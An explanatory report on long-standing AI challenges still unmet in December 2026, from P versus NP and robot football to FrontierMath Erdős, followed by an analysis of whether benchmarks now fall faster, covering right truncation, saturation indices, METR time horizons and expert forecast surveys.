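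Google published a fuller account of its failures. For a week in December 2025, its researchers ran a mathematical agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked "open" in Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers remained after each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
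| Answers that Aletheia's own checker thought might be correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressed the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were to misread or badly worded questions, many of them trivial. Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and finding those took the experts longer than checking the mathematics. That left four new solutions, or about 0.6 percent of the problems tried, and the experts thought none of the four worth a research paper by itself. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

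The success rate rose from 0.6 to 2.5 to at most 9 percent in less than a year, but the three projects tried different problems and counted success differently. DeepMind's second team used only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, and OpenAI's count includes partial results.

The ages of Erdős problems are also misleading. Feng and colleagues conclude that the ones Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. In Bloom's database, "open" roughly means that at least one mathematician searched the internet and found no solution. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

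The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no reported progress are right-censored, meaning that their waiting time has started but not yet ended. Most of them received only one prompt, while Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for six weeks. Current models may solve some of the 3,600 once an expert spends that long on them.

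## Challenges still unmet in December 2026

At least eight well-known challenges remained open in early December 2026. The oldest, P versus NP, dates from 1971, and the newest is a set of office tasks from October 2026. Some need better robots, others need a new mathematical idea, and one might be settled in a few days if somebody organised the test.

### P versus NP, 1971

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Suppose the problem is to find out whether any of 100 given numbers add up to one million. Checking a proposed answer takes at most 99 additions, but there are about 10³⁰ possible selections to try. If P equals NP, this problem and every other problem with quickly checkable answers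 can be solved quickly.

新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, traces the P versus NP problem to a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel observed that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions. Stephen Cook gave the problem its modern form in 1971, and it later became a Millennium Prize problem. The challenge is therefore 55 years old, although Cook, like Riemann, posed his problem for people rather than machines to solve.

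The nearest result came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, less than four hours apart. The conjecture, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables too, the two formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs.

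Because of those signs, subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a program can turn most of the table into zeros and finish a 30-by-30 table in roughly 27,000 steps. The same subtraction changes the permanent, and the best known method for computing it takes about 2³⁰, or a billion, steps. Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication could compute the permanent of an n-by-n table in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

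Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least about

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually outgrow it. They do so very slowly. If c were 1, Anthropic's bound would overtake n³ only for tables with more than 500 billion rows. Both bounds are also far below the 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

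VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP because Valiant's conjecture covers only a restricted kind of computation. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that this kind of computation may only add and multiply, and must give the right formula whatever numbers go in. An ordinary program can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, so it has many more possible shortcuts, and a proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out all of them.

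Specialists disagree about how much closer the new proofs bring mathematicians to settling P versus NP. Tom Gur of Cambridge said that the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP still needs new methods, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Fellow complexity theorist Lance Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

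Fortnow's point about the lack of an approach is a good reason for caution, but it would have applied to VP ≠ VNP a month earlier. Failed attempts are also an unreliable guide to which problems will stay unsolved. In August 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof the following month.

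### Football against the world champions, 1997

RoboCup, a yearly robot football competition, began in Japan in August 1997, three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Its founders wanted a successor to chess that would require a body. They proposed that by the middle of the century a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots should beat the winners of the most recent World Cup under the official rules. The challenge has stood for 29 years, with 24 left until 2050.

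The robots are still far from that standard. In June 2025 humanoid robots played three-a-side matches in Beijing without human control, and staff carried some off on stretchers after falls. A World Cup player runs about ten kilometres in a match and sprints at more than 30 kilometres an hour, while turning, jumping and colliding with opponents. A robot would need similar speed, balance and endurance from a battery it can carry. It would also have to be safe to tackle, or no professional team would agree to play. Chess programs needed none of these abilities, because a person moved Deep Blue's pieces.

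### A strict Turing test, 2002

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in a typed conversation. He left many details open, and several later programs "passed" by fooling some of their judges for a few minutes. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass before the end of 2029. Each put up $10,000, with the winnings going to charity, and they agreed on detailed rules:

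1. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with the machine and with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours.
2. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
3. The judges also rank all four from most to least human, and the machine's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

The nearest well-known result comes from a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, and then judged which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of cases. Kapor and Kurzweil's judges would have two hours, enough to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.

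This challenge may remain unmet more from lack of effort than from difficulty. A company would gain little from winning, and most chatbots are trained to say that they are machines, so someone would have to prepare one specially to pretend otherwise. The test would take each judge only eight hours. But the result of a five-minute test is weak evidence of how a machine would do in a two-hour conversation with a determined judge. The bet remains open until someone holds the longer test or the deadline passes.

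### Coffee in a strange kitchen, by 2010

By 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had said in interviews that he doubted a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. Others later turned his remark into a test of general intelligence.

Most people can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen without thinking, but the task combines several hard problems for a robot. Cupboards open in different ways, coffee comes in jars, bags and capsules, and a mistake can break a mug or spill boiling water. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, which covers part of the task.

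Wozniak also never said how many kitchens a robot must try, how often it may fail, how long it may take or who should judge. Some people would accept one successful video, while others would want a robot to succeed in 95 of 100 homes, which would require 100 willing households to test. As robots improve, the coffee test may be met by some standards and unmet by others for several years.

### Driving anywhere, 2014

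DARPA's 2005 race required a car to finish one desert course. A much broader goal appeared in January 2014, when the standards body SAE International published a scale of driving automation. At level 5, the highest, a car can drive itself in any conditions a human driver could manage, with nobody ready to take over. At level 4, it can do so only within set limits, such as one city or good weather.

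The taxi company Waymo opened a level 4 service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and later expanded to other American cities. Its cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. To reach level 5, they would mainly have to handle unusual places and conditions, such as unmapped tracks, heavy snow or a police officer directing traffic by hand. A taxi company can avoid most of these and still serve the busiest and most profitable areas, so it has little reason to handle them all.

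Proving success would also take a lot of driving. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is no more dangerous than they are, a company would have to drive it about 270 million miles without a fatal accident. Even this would establish safety only for the mix of roads and weather in the trial, while level 5 covers all roads and weather.

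### Gary Marcus's five tests, 2022

In 2022 Elon Musk said that he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied with five things he expected machines to be unable to do by then, and offered to bet $100,000 that they would not manage three of them:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and why they act as they do;
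- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and their motives;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- take any proof from the mathematical literature and convert it into a form that a computer can check.

Musk did not take Marcus's bet, and progress on its five tests has been uneven. The cooking test is a harder version of Wozniak's coffee-making test and remains unmet for the same reasons. The last test, formalising mathematical proofs, is close to being met, since an Anthropic model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. But Marcus specified "arbitrary" proofs, so one famous example is not enough.

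The other three are hard to judge because they use words such as "accurately", "reliably" and "bug-free", and Marcus set no error rate or human baseline. Large programs written by people usually contain bugs too, so the coding test, taken literally, would demand more than most professionals achieve. Anyone settling the bet would first have to agree with Marcus on how many films, novels and programs to use and what score would count as a pass.

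### FrontierMath Erdős, August 2026

FrontierMath Erdős has one of the clearest standards of any recent challenge. It consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. To solve one, a machine must prove or disprove it in Lean. The research group Epoch AI built the test with Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems.

Bloom had criticised people for measuring AI progress by the number of Erdős problems solved, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. He therefore chose the most interesting and apparently difficult of the 652 that were still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). He included a problem only if a human solution to it would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The choice reflects his own taste, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics. Epoch AI's *Announcing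 FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run programs and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access and no human help. A separate program then checks any proof it submits.

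Epoch AI first tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, an Epoch AI test of very hard problems with known answers.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, in that run, but the solution did not count because it cost $405 at the correct prices. Epoch AI had used the prices of an older model, which were about half as high, because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices.

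Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different software. These attempts do not count towards its score. The table shows every conjecture it solved, including the two from the main run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
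| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The main run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. Of the other 63, Astra tried 56 between two and five times, making 172 attempts in all, and failed every time. This does not prove that Astra could not solve them. Its record on problems 548 and 571 suggests that it may have a one-in-three chance per attempt of solving some conjectures, and at that rate it would fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time.

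Problem 1 is the most notable of the five because Erdős worked on it in 1931, at the age of 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best previous construction, the largest number was about 22 percent of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

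Having to write proofs in Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. OpenAI's model settled the unit distance problem in 18 pages in May 2026, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite. The money can therefore run out before a model with a correct idea finishes the code.

By 29 October people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. On 24 November OpenAI published papers that settled another of the 68, the sunflower conjecture, according to an article by the mathematician Gil Kalai summarised on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page. A sunflower is a group of sets that share the same core, no two of which have anything else in common, such as {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4,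 5} and {1, 6, 7}. The conjecture concerns how large a collection of sets can be without containing a sunflower.

That makes at least 18 solved and at most 50 still open, a little over three months after Bloom chose them. The 3 percent score measures what one model could do in one attempt for $300, so it is a poor guide to how long the whole list will take to solve. Solving part of the list does not complete the challenge, and because Bloom put no upper limit on difficulty, some of the remaining problems may be far harder than the first 18. A few might be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms of mathematics.

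### Ordinary work at a research group, October 2026

Epoch AI also tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet". In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of general AI ability. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

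Eleven tasks from one small organisation are a narrow sample, and the employer set the standard. Still, the result is striking compared with what the same generation of models can do in mathematics and games. Mantell and Stewart also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Games and Lean proofs have clear results, so a developer can reward a model for succeeding as it practises. No automatic score exists for whether a research article makes a worthwhile point, which probably explains some of the difference.

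### Obstacles and ages

The table groups the eight challenges by what seems to be the main obstacle to meeting each one. Several have more than one obstacle, so choosing the main one is a matter of judgement. Ages are in years.

| Main obstacle | Challenge | Declared | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematical ideas | P versus NP | 1971 | 55 |
| New mathematical ideas, and the budget for each attempt | Rest of FrontierMath Erdős | August 2026 | 0.3 |
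| Physical skill | Football against the world champions | 1997 | 29 |
| Physical skill and a vague standard | Coffee in a strange kitchen | by 2010 | at least 16 |
| Rare conditions and the cost of testing | Driving anywhere | 2014 | almost 13 |
| Lack of effort to hold the test | Strict Turing test | 2002 | 24 |
| Vague standard, and physical skill for the cook | Marcus's five tests | 2022 | 4 |
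| Quality of open-ended work | Epoch AI's office tasks | October 2026 | 0.1 |

The age of an unmet challenge does not indicate what is needed to meet it. The football challenge and the strict Turing test are five years apart in age, but the football challenge needs robots that nobody can yet build, while the Turing test needs three judges, three volunteers and a suitably prepared chatbot. P versus NP and the remaining Erdős conjectures both need new mathematics, although one challenge is more than 150 times as old as the other.

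The age of an Erdős problem is no better as a guide to whether a model can resolve it. Problem 1 was probably the oldest one still open, at 95 years, and a model disproved it for $405. Many of the 63 conjectures that Astra failed to resolve in the same tests were decades younger.

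## Has the time to solution shortened?

Some of the apparent shortening is real, but the way people choose and count challenges would make recent waits look short even if nothing had changed. Chess stood for almost forty years after Herbert Simon's forecast, while GPQA, the science test for specialists, stood for ten months. Many researchers take contrasts like this as evidence that machines now meet new challenges much sooner than they used to.

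### The charts

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew the best-known chart of the trend. It has a line for each of several popular benchmarks, and the lines for newer benchmarks climb to human level more steeply. They wrote that machines used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance but now routinely did so within a few years.

To put different tests on one chart, they rescaled the scores. Contextual AI gives the formula in its 2023 update of the chart:

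scaled score = (X − H) / |B − H|

In the formula (X − H)/(H − B), X is a system's score, H is the human baseline, and B is the best score in the paper that introduced the test. For the language test GLUE, B was 70.0 and H was 87.1, a gap of 17.1 points. The program that scored 83.9 in May 2019 was 3.2 points below the human baseline, which gives a value of −0.19. XLNet's score of 88.4 gives +0.08.

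Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches human level at 0. Its average slope between those points depends only on how long machines took to reach human level on that test, so the chart mainly compares those times.

The 2023 update added harder tests, such as HellaSwag, and their lines were slightly less steep. Contextual AI attributes this to the harder tests and to a new testing method that gave models few or no solved examples. The waiting times are consistent with the less steep lines, as SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and SuperGLUE lasted between 9 and 20 months, while MMLU lasted 39 and HellaSwag up to 46. Waiting times have not shortened steadily, even among language tests.

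Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, uses a different scale, giving each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. On this scale, GLUE started at 80 percent and GPT-3's first MMLU score was 49 percent. That difference disappears when both tests start at −1.

By this measure, AI systems have matched or passed people on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the best system went from about 60 percent of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100 percent in 2025. (The raw scores were lower. The best one in the survey's own timeline for 2025 is about 77 percent.)

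Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* said that AI was mastering new benchmarks "faster than ever". The 2026 edition says that tests meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months, but later in the same chapter it says that harder tests often remain useful for "only a few years".

Other summaries are just as imprecise. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) gives "several years" for Switchboard and ImageNet and "about a year" for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Counting from each test's release, machines took about 24 years to reach human level on Switchboard and six on ImageNet, but roughly one to two years on the three language tests. Machines did reach human level faster on the newer tests, but those all test language, while the older ones test speech and vision. According to Meta AI's *Dynabench* announcement, the project began with language because rapid saturation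 affected that field most.

### Right truncation

Suppose that every challenge takes a whole number of years from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and that this never changes. The average wait is then 5.5 years. At the end of 2026, somebody lists all the challenges that machines have met and groups them by date of declaration. A challenge declared at the end of 2024 can be on the list only if it took one or two years, so the listed challenges from that date average 1.5 years. The other 80 percent of challenges declared then are still open.

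| Declared at the end of | Waits that could have ended by 2026 | Share already met | Average wait of those met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 or earlier | 1 to 10 years | 100% | 5.5 years |
| 2018 | 1 to 8 years | 80% | 4.5 years |
| 2020 | 1 to 6 years | 60% | 3.5 years |
| 2022 | 1 to 4 years | 40% | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 1 to 2 years | 20% | 1.5 years |

The average time to solution falls by half a year for each later year of declaration, although machines are meeting challenges no faster than before. The whole decline comes from right truncation. The average includes only challenges that machines have already met, so a recently declared challenge is counted only if it was met quickly.

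Grouping challenges by the year they were met avoids the problem only if people declare the same number every year. If the number of new challenges doubles every two years, the average wait among those met in any one year is 3.1 years instead of 5.5, because most challenges are recent.

Real lists have the same gap. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) sorts benchmarks by whether any model has scored at least 80 percent, and predicts that models will pass that mark on many of the rest within a year or two. Until they do, an average over solved tests leaves out those benchmarks, along with tests that people abandoned. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a count in which only about half of benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The charts are less misleading than the averages, since the 2023 version includes an unfinished line for the test BIG-Bench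 Hard.

The simplest remedy is to give every challenge the same amount of time and count those that machines fail to meet. In the invented example, machines meet 20 percent of challenges within two years, regardless of when they were declared. The next table applies this test to 26 well-known challenges that are at least two years old.

| Declared | Met within two years | Not met within two years |
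|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | DARPA's desert race, counted from its first running | Chess, checkers, the 1971 speech targets, Go, Diplomacy, Switchboard, robot football, poker, the strict Turing test, ImageNet, coffee in a strange kitchen |
| 2011 to 2019 | StarCraft II, Dota 2, GLUE, SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE | Winograd schemas, driving anywhere, SQuAD 1.1 (by F1), HellaSwag, ARC-AGI-1, the olympiad gold medal |
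| 2020 to 2024 | GPQA | MMLU, Gary Marcus's five tests |

Machines met one of the 12 challenges in the oldest group within two years, and five of the 11 in the middle group. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 6 percent of the time. So after the correction for right truncation, the evidence that the time to solution shortened is only moderate. Three challenges are too few to tell whether the shortening continued after 2019.

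The list may also be biased. Old challenges often became famous because they stood for a long time, and people have forgotten many that were met quickly, but a recent test can become well known within weeks.

### How far behind machines were at the start

A second explanation is that people now declare a challenge when machines are already close to meeting it. The table compares the first score on each test with the human baseline and gives the waits in months.

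| Test | Released | First score | Human baseline | First score as share of baseline | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 80% | under 15 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 66.3 | 89.5 | 74% | 9 |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | under 50 | 95.6 | under 53% | at most 46 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9 | 89.8 | 49% | 39 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39 | 65 | 60% | 10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 10 | at most 53 | about 19% or less | 8 |
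| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5 | about 48 | about 1% | 5 |

The explanation fits the four tests from 2018 to 2020 well. On GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, programs started at 74 percent or more of the human score and passed it within 15 months. On the other two, they started at about half the human score and took more than three years to pass it.

Starting closer to the human score does not explain why machines matched it sooner on the later tests. They started only a little closer on GPQA than on MMLU, but reached the human score in about a quarter of the time. Guessing earns 25 percent on both tests, and measured from that baseline, machines started 29 percent of the way to the expert score on MMLU and 35 percent of the way on GPQA. On the two ARC tests, they started much further behind and reached the human score even sooner than on GPQA.

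However, a low first score does not prove that a test is hard. ARC-AGI-3 squares a player's efficiency, so a model that makes slow progress scores almost nothing. A test may also require one particular ability, in which case scores can stay near zero until a new kind of model has it.

Test makers know that models' first scores on a new test can be too high. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises them to aim for a first score between 0.1 and 10 percent. It also quotes Ofir Press, who helped create SWE-bench, recommending questions so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times as good.

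It has become difficult to make a test on which models score zero. On a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said that this used to be almost too easy. His colleague Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, a test in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its code, by reading its documentation and trying it out. He had meant the test to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before it came out. One of those tasks was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

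MirrorCode also shows a weakness in measuring from the release date. A test can take months or years to build, and models improve in the meantime, so some of the time that a challenge stands may pass before anyone announces it. This unmeasured time matters more when models are improving quickly.

### Human baselines and effort

The choice of human baseline can change the measured wait from nothing to years, as it did on MMLU when experts were used instead of crowdworkers. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the experts' score on GPQA rises from 65 to 74 percent if the mistakes they acknowledged are excluded. o1-preview scored 73 percent on a subset of the questions, which would beat the first baseline but fall just short of the second.

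Changing baselines explain part of the fall from decades to months. A chess program had to beat the world champion, while a GLUE program had to beat briefly trained crowdworkers. If chess programs had only needed to beat a player rated about 1500, as Mac Hack did in 1967, the challenge would have stood for ten years instead of almost forty.

Between GLUE and GPQA, the human baselines became harder to match, as specialists replaced crowdworkers. That should have lengthened the time machines took to reach them, which makes GPQA's ten months more impressive.

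The third explanation is that attempting a challenge now takes less effort. IBM needed a dedicated team and special chips to play chess, but a company with a general-purpose model can try a new test on the day it comes out. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that large AI developers published between 2022 and 2025.

Greater effort really does shorten the wait, whereas right truncation only makes it look shorter. Someone who wants to know how long a new test will last should not correct for effort, since the next test will probably get at least as much attention. Measuring whether AI methods are improving faster does require correcting for it, but nobody has recorded the hours and computing power that went into each challenge.

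Test makers are also working harder. The host of Epoch AI's podcast mentioned new tests that cost millions of dollars. The extra work should make tests last longer, so the two kinds of effort partly cancel out.

### Sixty benchmarks at one moment

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks of different ages at a single time instead of timing each one. They used a saturation index on which 1 means that the leading systems are too close to tell apart. Twenty-nine benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

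Among tests less than 24 months old, 42.9 percent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than 60 months old. The trend is weak. Even if the 60 tests were split evenly between these two groups, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 points, more than the 11.6-point difference itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reasonably treats the trend as suggestive rather than as a law of how benchmarks age.

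Akhtar and colleagues also call the trend modest and statistically insignificant. They still conclude that age is one of the two strongest predictors of saturation, because it had a consistent effect in a model that included many properties at once. The other is the number of test items, but that relationship is partly built into their index, which divides by a standard error that shrinks as tests get larger. Once they allowed for age, how often researchers cited a benchmark made no significant difference. Nor did keeping the test questions private, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

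A surprisingly low 54.5 percent of tests more than five years old are saturated. Suppose that the younger group is one year old on average, and that tests saturate at a constant rate and stay saturated. If 42.9 percent saturate in the first year, about 97 percent should be saturated after six years.

One possible reason is that new tests saturate much faster than old ones did. Another is how the benchmarks were selected. Most were included only if they appeared in at least five developers' reports, and developers tend to drop a test that no longer separates their models, so the old tests still in use may be unusually slow to saturate. The figures cannot distinguish between these reasons.

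A period effect would also produce similar shares in both groups. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the best scores on every major benchmark it covers rose between 2020 and 2025. This supports a period effect, although it doesn't show whether the rise was speeding up.

Saturation in this sense also differs from human-level performance. On LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, the leading models were about one point apart and the index was 0.99. But the models scored only about 79 percent, so they may have been stuck at the same level. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the index was slightly lower at 0.92, but the leaders scored between 98 and 99 percent and had little left to gain.

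Conversely, a test can remain useful after a model passes the experts. This happened on GPQA ten months after the test's release, but Burnham considers GPQA saturated only after two years, and in between it could still show which models were better. "Benchmarks now fall in months" can therefore refer to passing the experts or to saturation, and for GPQA saturation took more than twice as long.

### Evidence that does not use waiting times

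METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress without declared challenges. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Right truncation cannot affect this measure, because it doesn't depend on when anyone declared a test or whether models have passed it.

Margondai and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

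Steady doubling in the length of tasks models can manage does not by itself shorten waiting times. Suppose a new test contains tasks 16 times as long as the best model can manage. That limit has to double four times, which takes 28 months if each doubling takes seven. The next test, set 16 times beyond the improved model, also takes 28 months. The wait shortens only if test makers set tests less far beyond current models or if doubling speeds up. At four months per doubling, the same test would last 16 months.

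The difference between seven and four months would therefore matter if it were reliable, but recent measurements are very uncertain. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of almost four doublings.

Results on these tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own internal use. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

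### The best case on each side

The average wait among solved tests, grouped by year of declaration, is weak evidence of shortening. Recent tests can be included only if they were solved quickly, and this right truncation alone would make the average fall. Comparing chess with GPQA is also weak evidence, because they differ in subject, human baseline and effort. The two-year comparison is better, and the best evidence comes from similar tests that began further from human level but were still solved sooner.

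A sceptic can answer that short waits may reflect when test makers choose to release a test and what they put in it. Test makers want scores that start low and then rise, since nobody learns much from a test on which every model scores zero for ten years. They also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train models on tasks of the same kind. There is little sign that waits have shortened for physical tasks. The robot football and coffee challenges are still open, and Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks.

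People who think the waits have shortened can reply that test makers have been trying to make their tests last. They hired specialists, threw out questions that current models could answer and aimed for first scores near zero. If models had improved at a constant pace, these tests should have lasted longer than GLUE, which its makers assembled mostly from existing datasets. Instead, models solved GPQA and the last two ARC tests sooner than GLUE.

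This reply is convincing for tasks with a clear score that a model can do on a computer. Machines seem to meet new challenges of that kind faster than they did before about 2016, though nobody has measured the difference well. For physical tasks and work that requires judgement, too few challenges have ended to show whether the waits are getting shorter.

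## Expert forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how long challenges would stand. Herbert Simon expected chess to take ten years, but it took almost forty, while Rémi Coulom guessed ten years for Go and it took two or three. Surveys and contests that ask many people the same questions give better evidence than single guesses. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on average, but most forecasts collected since 2021 about language and mathematics predicted slower progress than occurred. The best-known forecasts that predicted success too early are about self-driving cars.

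### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed authors from leading AI conferences three times. In 2016, 352 people replied, or 21 percent of those contacted. The second survey, in 2022, drew 738 replies, a rate of 17 percent (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The third, in October 2023, covered six conferences and journals instead of two and drew 2,778 replies, a rate of 15 percent (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

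In the surveys, each researcher estimated when a few milestones would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve them in less than a year if it chose to. Half the researchers named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of feasibility. The others gave the chance of feasibility within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years.

Surveys ask some researchers to name the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being met, and others to give the chance that it will be met within a fixed period. The two versions should agree, but the second usually produces later dates. In 2023, researchers who named years gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 17 years. Among those who gave chances for fixed periods, the figure was 34 years.

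Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median dates from the first two surveys with events up to 2023. The table shows some of his figures, with a newer date for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Met |
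|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its own moves in computer games | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
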